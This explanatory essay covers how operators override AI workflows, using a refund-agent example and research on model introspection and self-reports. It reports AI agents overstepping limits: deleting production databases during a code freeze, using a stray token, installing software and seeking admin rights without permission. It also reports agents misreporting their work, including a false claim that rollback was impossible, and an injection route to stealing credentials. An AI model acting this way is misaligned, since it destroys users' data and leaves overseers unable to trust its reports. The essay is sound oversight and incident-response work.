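# Rehearsing human override of AI workflows: evidence, restriction, fallback and diagnosis without the model's own account

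## What overriding an AI workflow involves

An AI workflow is a chain of work in which an AI model makes some of the decisions or takes some of the actions, together with the software, data and people around the model. Companies use such workflows to answer customers, change computer code, update records and pay out money. An override is any human intervention that changes what the workflow would otherwise do, by removing some of its powers, stopping it, or having the work done another way. The person who intervenes is the operator, who is responsible for the running workflow and is allowed to intervene in it.

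The need for overrides grows as companies give AI systems more autonomy. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of 30 prominent products, found that business agents are at level 1 or 2 of its autonomy scale during design and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, where higher levels mean less human involvement. Some agents have already caused damage. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, for example, coding agents deleted live databases.

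### The parts of a workflow

The model at the centre of the workflow is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot pay anyone or delete anything. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools that let it act. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent files the receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether it should look up the company's policy before it tries again. Agents are useful largely because they can take unscripted steps like this one, but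 such steps also make their behaviour harder to reconstruct afterwards than that of a fixed script.

A tool is any service or program that the model can call on, such as email, a database or a payment system. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts tools into those that fetch data, those that change something in another system, and those that call on other agents. OpenAI advises builders to rate the risk of each tool: whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. In an emergency, an operator can also use these ratings to decide which tools to take away first.

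The harness is the ordinary software that connects a model to tools, files and accounts and carries out its requests. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the tools themselves as part of the harness, while the company's post on trustworthy agents limits the term to the model's instructions and guardrails. The useful definition for an operator is in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. Requests pass through that loop before they become actions, so it is a natural place to record or block them.

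To act in another system, the workflow needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that the other system accepts as proof of permission. Credentials matter to an override because they can keep working after the session that used them ends. In an early design of its hosted agent service, Anthropic ran the code that the model wrote in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who hid instructions in a document could have used them to make the model reveal the tokens, then started new sessions with those tokens and given them work. Anthropic's engineers moved the tokens to a vault that the agent cannot reach. Security practitioners whom Billy Hurley interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with credentials that expire. An operator can then revoke one agent's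 access without locking out a colleague.

Two other parts of the workflow, queues and delegated agents, keep running after the model stops. A queue is a list of actions that other software will carry out without further instructions from the model. A delegated agent is a second agent that has taken over part of the work. In the one-way transfer that OpenAI calls a handoff, the second agent takes control and the first need not stay involved. Anthropic acknowledges that users no longer see a single thread of actions when agents share work, and says it is still exploring methods for overseeing such work.

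### A refund workflow

As an example, a retailer uses an agent to decide refund claims. The retailer and all its figures are invented, but the task is realistic. OpenAI's guide lists refund approval in customer service as a task that suits agents, because it requires judgement about exceptions.

The agent reads each claim along with the retailer's refund policy document. When it approves a claim, it places a payout in a queue, which holds the payout for 30 minutes before releasing it to the payment system. It delegates writing customer letters and retrying failed payouts to a second agent, which has its own credential for the payment system.

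The workflow runs around the clock and makes 50 payouts an hour, or 1,200 a day. The average payout is $60, so it pays out $3,000 an hour, or $72,000 a day. At any moment, about 25 payouts worth about $1,500 in total are waiting in the queue, where an operator can still stop them.

Suppose the agent begins to approve claims that the policy excludes. Someone may have edited the policy document badly, or the harness may be supplying last year's version. A customer may have hidden an instruction in a claim, or the model's vendor may have updated the model overnight. All four causes look the same to the accounts department, which sees only payments that should not have been made.

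### Restricting, stopping and falling back

The operator has three kinds of override, which differ most clearly in what they leave running. Restricting a workflow removes some of its powers while the rest keeps running. Stopping it ends all action by the workflow, including queued and delegated action. The fallback is how the work gets done while the AI is restricted or stopped. In the refund case, the three might look like this:

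| | First agent | Payout queue | Second agent | Customers' refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Reads claims and recommends a decision; cannot place payouts | Releases only what a member of staff has approved | Writes letters; cannot retry payouts | Continue, more slowly |
| Stop | No action | Releases nothing | No action | Cease |
| Fall back, after a stop | No action | Takes payouts from staff only | No action | Staff decide claims by hand |

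Other restrictions include a cap on the size of a payout or on the number per hour. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, lists a similar range of measures for the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring. They run from slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities, through suspension and shutdown, to moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. As drafted, the bill covers only companies that offer other people an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not apply to our retailer, but the list is a sensible checklist for a company of any size.

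Stopping is the override people most easily get wrong, because switching off the model feels like stopping the workflow. In the refund workflow, switching off the model would leave 25 payouts in the queue, and all of them would go out over the next half hour. The second agent has its own credential and could keep retrying failed payouts for as long as it found any. A verified stop is therefore one after which independent records show no further action. An independent record comes from a system that the suspect model neither writes to nor controls, such as the payment company's own ledger in this case.

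An order to stop may not stop everything, as trading halts in American financial markets show. Exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day before 3:25 p.m., which happened four times in March 2020. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. securities regulator, trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds halted in good time, as did trading in the great majority of some 900,000 options series. About 5,000 options trades still came through after the halts and had to be nullified. The SEC judged that the mechanism had worked as intended, which seems fair given these numbers, but someone had to check the trade records to find those 5,000 trades. Similarly, the kill-switch bill requires a company that receives a shutdown order to confirm that it has complied, and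 the government must then verify this itself through audit, telemetry or inspection.

### The operator's four tasks

To override an AI workflow, the operator has to find evidence of what it has done, limit what it can do next, explain its state to other people, and keep the work going.

In the refund case, evidence means a list of the payouts made since the trouble began, with the claim and policy version behind each. Limiting means applying one of the restrictions in the table or stopping the workflow. The explanation should be a state statement, which is a short, dated account of what the workflow is doing, has done and can still do, and of what is unknown. Customer service needs this statement before customers start calling, and so does whoever decides about the money. Keeping the work going means that customers with valid claims still get paid.

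These tasks can conflict. Restarting a server may clear a fault but also erase the evidence of it. A complete stop protects the retailer's money but creates a backlog of honest claims, which grows by 50 payouts an hour if the usual rate holds. IT Brew's reasons why a shutdown is hard in practice include disruption to services that depend on the AI and doubt over whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to order it. An organisation may well hesitate to use a working shutdown switch if it has no other way of doing the work.

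### Testing a control and rehearsing its use

Checking that a switch works requires a different kind of practice from checking that the people on shift can use it in time with what they have at hand. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) makes this distinction in its guidance for U.S. federal agencies. It uses the word "test" only for systems and components, which an organisation checks against measurable criteria in conditions as close to normal operation as it can manage. In an exercise, people with roles in an emergency plan work through a simulated emergency, either by discussing it around a table or by carrying out their duties in a simulated environment.

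In a test, the retailer's engineer might close the queue on a quiet afternoon, confirm that no payout leaves it, revoke the second agent's credential and check that the payment system now rejects it. A drill is a planned exercise in which operators carry out an override on a staged fault. It might begin at two in the morning with an inject, a piece of staged information such as a message from the bank about an odd run of refunds. Unlike the engineer's test, the drill checks whether the person on duty can work out that the message concerns the AI workflow, find the instructions, log in and confirm that the money has stopped, and whether she knows that she may act without waking a director.

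Google's disaster exercises showed that staff could not always find or use documented emergency procedures. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes these annual exercises, in which staff deliberately break live systems and bar key people from helping. Google had a documented emergency communications plan, but at the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. At the next, more than 100 people did, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. Then a caller put the line on hold, and everyone else heard the hold music. In a simulated power cut, data centre staff needed diesel for the generators but did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card. This is one company's account of its own programme, and it does not measure whether the exercises improved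 responses to real emergencies, but a check of the documents alone would have caught few of these failures.

Rehearsals of this kind have a long history. Google's engineers founded their disaster recovery testing programme in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. American exchanges have had market-wide trading halts since 1988, following the crash of October 1987. They now test the halts every year, and certain firms must take part, as MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026) shows. Airline pilots use flight simulators to rehearse emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in the air.

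AI companies are now writing procedures that depend on the same human abilities. OpenAI revised its emergency response after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor will alert staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, and that they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Until then, the response depends largely on what a responder can establish in half an hour. In the refund workflow, that is just long enough for every payout queued at the time of the alarm to leave the queue.

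Policymakers have so far focused more on the technical means of override than on the people who must use it. Lieu defended his bill by saying that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", but the bill requires a technical capability and contains no duty to rehearse. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness. This ranking is informed opinion, and the paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that could profit from its recommendations. The ranking also covers plans rather than rehearsals, and having a plan does not ensure that people can use it, since only one person at Google could find the plan it already had.

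An AI workflow adds a difficulty that older fields did not have in this form. A jammed valve or a faulty trading program cannot explain what it did, so people check the instruments and the records. An AI agent asked why it approved a batch of refunds will produce an answer, probably within seconds and in good prose. That answer is a self-diagnosis, the suspect model's own account of what it did, why, and what can be repaired. Checking the payment ledger may take a login, a query and a phone call, so it is tempting to rely on the self-diagnosis instead, especially at two in the morning. What must people be able to do when the component in doubt is also the easiest source of an explanation?

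## Why the model's account of its own failure cannot settle the cause

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which sells tools for writing and hosting software. He had declared a freeze on code changes, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. By Lemkin's account, quoted by LatestLY, the agent then wrote that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that every version of this one was gone. He ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

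Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known what the platform could do. The right answer was available elsewhere. The Stack quotes a passage, apparently from Replit's documentation, that describes the rollback function as covering "any database changes". According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that users could restore a backup with one click.

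The PocketOS case followed in April 2026. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a coding agent that hit a credential mismatch while working in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups. Jer Crane of PocketOS published the story under a title that ended "It Confessed in Writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warned readers to treat the details with skepticism because some came from the chatbot.

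The facts in the two cases have different sources:

| | Established without relying on the agent | Known only from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent deleted production data, as Masad confirmed; the rollback restored it | That rollback was impossible, which was false; that the agent had "panicked" |
| PocketOS | The volume and its backups disappeared; Railway recovered the data from backups of its own | Why the agent chose to delete the volume |

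A provider's records can show when a deletion command arrived and with which token, but not why the agent sent it. The confession seemed to fill that gap, but it also drew attention to the agent's judgement. Crane put more weight on the systems around the agent, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and tokens carried broad permissions. Railway later changed its interface to delay deletions. An operator who took the confession as the explanation might have written the agent a sterner instruction instead, even though the existing instructions had failed to stop the agent in both of these cases.

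People can also blame an agent for something a person did. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a collection of 244 verified incidents, describes a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and found human error.

### How the account comes about

Suppose the operator of the refund workflow asks the agent, "Why did you approve these 40 claims?" The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, as much of the earlier conversation and tool output as fits, and her question. The model then generates an answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as memory-less functions and leaves it to the harness to keep track of state. The model therefore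 has no private record of the afternoon's decisions and works from the earlier text, including its own words. Traces of the original computation may survive in that process, but nothing guarantees that the answer draws on them.

The model also lacks any fact that is missing from the prompt, unless it uses a tool to fetch it. Whether a rollback will work is usually such a fact, because it depends on how somebody set up the database. Kaya and colleagues gave small open models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems, then tried to recover whatever the models destroyed. Under default settings, permanent loss of protected rows ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure partly reflects the researchers' own set-up, which had cleared a log that could have helped with recovery.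 The same deletion on the same product may therefore be final on one server and reversible on another, so even an agent that knows a great deal about databases has to check how the particular server is set up.

The wording of the question also shapes the answer. When asked to score its own behaviour, Replit's agent gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe, according to Tom's Hardware. When Lemkin pressed it for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A person might say this to an angry customer, and nothing in the published record shows that it describes a process inside the model.

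*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that went from analysing technical material to installing software without permission, and then tried to obtain administrator powers, which a safeguard blocked. Without being asked, the agent reported a technical failure caused by a missing dependency. In a later structured debrief, it gave an account much closer to a breach of policy. The investigators recommend structured questions over unprompted reports, which seems sensible, but the second account could just as well reflect the answer the debrief's questions seemed to invite. This is a single incident, so it can't show how often an agent's explanations differ in this way.

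A false explanation can also persist after the conversation ends if the workflow stores it. In *Reflexion*, an agent design, the agent writes a note about each failed attempt and reads it before the next one. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines logs of such agents and finds notes with invented causes. The agents could hardly avoid inventing causes when they knew only that they had failed. The logs come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents do this, but they still give operators a reason to keep unchecked explanations out of a workflow's memory.

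### The argument for independent evidence

The case against relying on the model's account has five premises, and it doesn't require the model to be dishonest.

1. A piece of evidence can decide between two causes only if it would probably look different under one than under the other.
2. The suspect model writes its account from material that the fault itself may have corrupted. If the harness supplied last year's refund policy, the agent will report that it followed the policy, and by its own lights it did.
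3. The facts that separate the possible causes often lie outside that material. The agent may have no way to know that its vendor updated the model overnight, or that a colleague edited the policy document an hour ago.
4. The model has no dependable view of its own processing that could make up for the missing facts.
5. The operator can't tell a sound account from an unsound one by reading it, because both come in the same fluent prose.

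The model's account therefore can't settle the cause by itself. The operator needs evidence that, if wrong, would be wrong for different reasons than the account.

The second premise is weaker for some faults than for others. A network failure might leave the model's material intact, and its account of events could then be accurate, but the operator doesn't yet know which kind of fault she has. The fourth premise is an empirical claim about present models and may weaken as they improve. Even without it, the argument would still hold for a large class of questions. For example, a model with perfect insight into its own workings would still have needed to check Replit's platform to know whether the rollback worked.

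*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how operators who skip this step repair the wrong part because the agent's fluent explanation leaves out the stored memory, retrieved document or permission that determined its action. They might retrain a model when they should have quarantined a memory, or blame a user's instruction when the text that caused the failure came from an untrusted tool.

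Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the difference in sources is worth. Suppose an operator thinks it equally likely that a rollback is possible and that it is impossible. Suppose also that agents of this type say "rollback is impossible" 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it is false. These figures are invented. After hearing the statement, her probability that rollback is impossible should be

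(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Suppose she tries to restore a backup to a spare machine instead. The attempt fails 99% of the time when rollback is impossible. It also fails 2% of the time when rollback is possible, perhaps because she picked the wrong backup.

| Evidence | Chance if rollback is impossible | Chance if rollback is possible | Belief that it is impossible, starting from 50% |
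|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it is impossible | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A test restore fails | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| A test restore succeeds | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The agent's statement is weak evidence because the agent would often make it in either case. It would be nearly as informative as the test only if the rate of false statements fell from 60% to about 2%. A more detailed or apologetic statement is no better evidence unless agents produce such statements less often when they are wrong.

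Asking the model again doesn't help much either. If the operator treated five repetitions as five independent pieces of evidence, her belief would rise from 50% to 88%. But the model generates each new answer from a conversation that already contains the earlier ones, so the later answers may add almost nothing. A fresh session removes that dependence, but the answers still come from the same model and possibly draw on the same faulty policy document.

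A failed restore shows only that one recovery route is closed, so an operator who concludes from it that the data is lost may be wrong. At PocketOS, the backups on the deleted volume were gone, but Railway had others. Kaya and colleagues describe a similar case at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, where a coding agent destroyed a production database along with its automated snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. A customer could not have found that snapshot through its own tests, so somebody had to ask the provider.

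### Experiments on what models can report about themselves

The fourth premise depends on whether models can observe and report their own processing. Ordinary conversation can't settle this, because a model trained on many human descriptions of thinking can produce similar ones whether or not they are accurate. Researchers therefore plant something inside the model and check whether the model reports it.

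In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept inserted into their activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text a model is processing. Lindsey recorded the activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activations during another conversation. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one. Control trials had no injection. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most suitable network layer and injection strength.

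That is evidence of some access, since the words in the prompt didn't give the answer away, but detection still failed 80% of the time under favourable conditions. Lindsey adds that when the models did detect correctly, they often added details that nobody could verify and that may be invented. These models are more than a year old, and Lindsey expects that the ability may grow with general capability.

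In another experiment, closer to the question an operator would ask, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier internal state, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to interview an agent after an incident. But tampering with that state can also lead the model to claim, with apparent sincerity, that it intended something it did not choose.

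Later studies have used smaller models and stricter scoring. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three open models to name the position or answer "none". The models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. With no injection, they still reported one in about 11% to 37% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 87% of clean trials when the researchers merely shuffled the digits labelling the positions. An operator would need to check reports this unreliable against other evidence.

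In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B. The model located the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when the researchers made the change at the first layer of the network, and 37.7% when they made it at a later layer. They also trained a simple statistical classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations. At an early stage of the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were no better than chance, so the activations contained information that the model could not report. Rubin and colleagues conclude that this kind of task may be easier than it looks, and that success on it need not imply wider access to the model's own computation.

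Other researchers have asked whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not work out. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues (2025) found no such privileged access when they asked models about their understanding of language. Zou and colleagues cite a contrasting result from Binder and colleagues, who showed that models predict their own behaviour better than an equally trained observer does. Both results may be right because they concern different abilities, and predicting what one will do differs from explaining why one did it.

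A model's self-report can also change when nothing relevant has changed. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four commercial models the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7. Some runs included a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a baseline, but it only returned a message saying it had done so. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task. When Szeider told the models to ignore such language and report only on task outcomes, two of the four still showed the effect.

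An operator who took the falling strain ratings as a sign that the work was going better would have been wrong in every run, whether or not the ratings refer to anything inside the model. A refund agent's reports could plausibly become more reassuring after it calls a tool named "verify totals" that verifies nothing, although Szeider didn't test that.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show that a model can do a job well and describe it badly. They trained a model to choose on behalf of fictional characters, such as a Gregor Samsa with firm but unstated preferences about the noise and price of washing machines. They then inferred from its choices how much weight it gave each feature, and separately asked it to state the weights. Partway through training, the choices matched the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but the stated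 weights matched the choices with a correlation of only 0.25. With more training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. An operator who judged the earlier model only by its work would have had little warning that its explanations were so poor.

A model's confidence also does not reliably indicate which of its reports are correct. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) compared the confidence that eight open models attached to reports about their internal state with whether those reports were correct. The score here is the probability that a correct report received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Two models beat chance, with scores of 0.65 and 0.59, and the other six did not.

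These experiments differ from a refund workflow. Injected activations are artificial, most of the models are small, and no study asked an agent why it had paid the wrong customer. The results suggest that models have some access to their own states, but this access varies so much with the model, the question and even the labels that an operator can't assume it in an emergency.

### What agents' reports leave out

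Studies that compare agents' reports with records of their actions come closer to ordinary work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the agent's final message with the harness's log of its tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The final message referred to about one action in eleven. When they gave a model only the message and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

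Much of this omission is harmless, because a summary is supposed to be shorter than the work and few developers want to hear about every file the agent opened. But operators should worry that the share left out didn't depend on whether the session later needed human correction, so a thin report isn't a sign of trouble. The further the work departed from the agent's original plan, the more closely the report resembled that plan. An agent that planned to check each claim against the policy, but then stopped, might leave a report that reads rather like the plan.

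Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how many statements in the reports were false. They had used a language model to judge the statements and then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The human coder found 63 statements unsupported by the log, and the judging model had accepted 37 of them.

Kaya and colleagues compared agents' reports with measured damage. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent damaged a database, it left no usable account, mostly because it ran out of permitted turns before it could write one. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. The researchers describe both figures as lower bounds because their scoring also passed some misleading reports. The models were small, but the larger figure is still a useful warning that an emergency procedure built around asking the agent may get no answer to evaluate.

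*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users complained about. In 10.3% of them, an agent misstated what it had done; in 3.2%, it gave a false account of the environment it was working in; and in 3.1%, it gave a false account of its tools or capabilities. One agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one. Replit's mistaken claim about rollback seems to belong with the errors about tools. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misreport overall. People are also more likely to complain about errors they have noticed.

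### Reasoning text written during the work

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, this text exists before the failure comes to light, so the investigator's questions can't have shaped it, and it may have influenced the action that followed.

Reading a model's reasoning can help diagnose a failure, as an example from OpenAI shows. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model's reasoning included a note that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. The model then labelled the letter's sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if it had counted them. Someone who saw only the letter could believe the labels, but the note in the reasoning gave grounds to check them.

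But a model's reasoning text can also leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers test this by adding something to a prompt that pushes the model towards an answer, then checking whether the stated reasoning accounts for it. Szeider cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showing that such additions can bias a model's reasoning, so the written steps are not always what produced the answer. Szeider also cites 2024 work by Madsen and colleagues finding that models' explanations of themselves had low faithfulness, meaning that they often failed to reflect how the model had reached its answer.

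Given these findings, if the refund agent's reasoning includes "the policy allows returns after 90 days", an investigator has good evidence that the agent produced those words before it approved the claim, and has reason to check the policy for such a sentence. The reasoning may never mention a hidden instruction in the customer's message, but that omission is poor evidence that no such instruction influenced the decision.

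Customers may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters. If the harness saves fuller reasoning, it belongs in the stored records, with the caveat that the suspect model wrote it.

### Training models to give better accounts

Self-reports may still become more reliable, and several groups are trying to improve them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the most direct attempt, in which the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgements. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and an admission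 never lowers the reward for the main answer, so in principle the model gains nothing by hiding a shortcut.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of failures that went unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have concealed or missed about 9% of its failures. If it misbehaved in a fifth, the share would be 22%.

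OpenAI also trained a model against a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. This suggests that a model can learn to report misconduct even as its conduct gets worse. If other laboratories reproduce this result in deployed agents, confessions could become a useful way to detect misconduct.

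Confessions would still miss much of what an operator needs. OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is more reassuring about deceit than about diagnosis, because a refund agent that unknowingly works from last year's policy has nothing to confess. A confession also covers only whether the model followed its instructions, so Lemkin couldn't have learned from one whether the rollback worked. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and an operator can't assume that the model she uses has had this training.

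A different line of research tries to make reports depend on the internal state that they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the value of a single unit inside their own networks. With ordinary training, the reports were accurate on normal text, but when the researchers changed the value directly, the reports often failed to reflect the change. The models had learned to infer the value from other clues. Reports inferred this way are usually accurate, but they are least reliable in unusual cases, when an accurate report is most needed.

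Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also altering the value during training, so that the clues were no longer enough. The improvement did not carry over to units or layers left out of the training, although more data could extend it. Reading one number inside a small network is also very different from explaining a decision about a refund. But the result shows that training can make a self-report depend on what it reports, and that a good score on normal cases doesn't prove this dependence.

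Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding directly by comparing the parts of a model that mattered for making choices with the parts that mattered for describing them. The overlap was greater in models that described themselves accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08 for the others. The method doesn't rely on trusting the model's report, but it needs access to the model's internals, which most customers of a hosted model lack. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that methods for explaining these mechanisms lag behind what the models can do. For now, an operator is unlikely to get such a test in the middle of an incident.

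It is fair to object that people misreport their reasons too. An engineer who runs the wrong command at the end of a long shift may give a sincere explanation that is mostly reconstruction, and organisations rightly interview her anyway. But a competent investigator also reads the command history, and doesn't close the case because she sounded sorry. Treating an agent's account the same way applies the ordinary standard for a witness who may have caused the failure. The engineer may remember useful details, such as what she saw on another screen or whom she telephoned. The agent can respond faster and at any hour, but its account calls for particular caution because it can generate a complete explanation whether or not it has the facts for one.

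### Using the account as a lead

A model's account can still save time. It may refer to a file, tool or policy version that nobody had thought to examine, and an investigator who ignores the account on principle could spend an hour finding the same lead.

Agolli (2026) supports this limited role in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a philosophical paper about agents that assess their own conclusions. Agolli argues that a negative self-assessment can properly mark a conclusion for further scrutiny without having the authority to overturn it. Agolli also explains that a good track record doesn't settle the matter, because a generally reliable assessment may be unreliable in exactly the cases where it conflicts with other evidence. Those cases are selected by the conflict, so they may not be representative. Similarly, an agent might describe its routine work correctly 95% of the time,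 but operators ask for a diagnosis after something has gone wrong, and those occasions are not a fair sample of its work.

The sensible procedure is to check each of the agent's claims without relying on the agent. To check whether it followed the current refund policy, the operator looks up which version the harness loaded. To check whether it has stopped making payments, she asks the payment company. To check whether a rollback is impossible, she tries a restore on a copy and calls the provider. She can use a different model to help interpret the evidence, but she needs to check its interpretation too.

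Some claims deserve quicker action than others because acting on them does less harm if they are wrong. If the refund agent reports that it may have paid claims twice, pausing payouts for a few minutes while someone checks the ledger does little harm. If it reports that the fault is fixed, and the operator restores its powers on that basis, the retailer could lose another $3,000 in the next hour. An operator who believes a report that lost data is gone for good may stop looking for it, or overwrite the disk from which someone could have recovered it. The agent's report alone is therefore never enough to declare a workflow safe or a loss final.

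## The records operators need at hand

An operator who suspects the refund agent has to answer five questions before she can judge any explanation of the fault: what the workflow is doing now, what it has already done, on whose authority it acted, what changed before the trouble started, and what is still pending. Ordinary software can record all five answers if somebody set up the records beforehand and the person on call can open them.

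### Five questions and their records

The most useful record of current activity is a log of tool calls kept at a gateway, a server that sits between the harness and the tools and forwards or refuses each request. The harness can keep a similar log, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit it. A gateway on a separate machine, where the agent has no account, avoids that problem.

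The gateway log shows what the workflow requested, which may differ from what happened. A payment request can fail, or a retry can turn one refund into two. To find out what the workflow did, the operator checks the systems it acted on, using the payment company's ledger and the orders database's audit log, which records who changed which entry and when.

Some actions may never pass through the gateway. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that tools may operate outside the boundary an organisation monitors. If the second agent uses its own credential to connect directly to the payment system, the gateway log could show no activity while payouts continue.

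The payment system's record of credential use shows which key authorised each payout. The key identifies the agent only if every agent has its own. In its interim advice of August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a unique identity for each agent, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

Separate keys show the operator which identity acted, but may not show who was directing it. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every entry carries the agent's trusted identity. To trace the action beyond that identity, the operator needs to find the session in which the agent made the request and the claim or message that prompted it.

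She also needs a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions, the policy document, the settings and the harness. The list should let her find which policy text the harness supplied for a claim, because a colleague may have corrected the document since. For pending work, she needs the contents of the payout queue and a separate list of the second agent's unfinished jobs.

These figures mean little without a baseline of normal activity. Suppose the retailer receives 72 claims an hour and the agent normally approves 70% of them, or about 50. If a fault pushed the approval rate to 95%, payouts would rise to about 68 an hour, which operators could mistake for a busy evening. They would be less likely to make that mistake if they looked at the approval rate. The retailer should calculate the baseline from a fixed period when the workflow was known to be sound, because an average updated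 every day would gradually include the effects of a slow fault.

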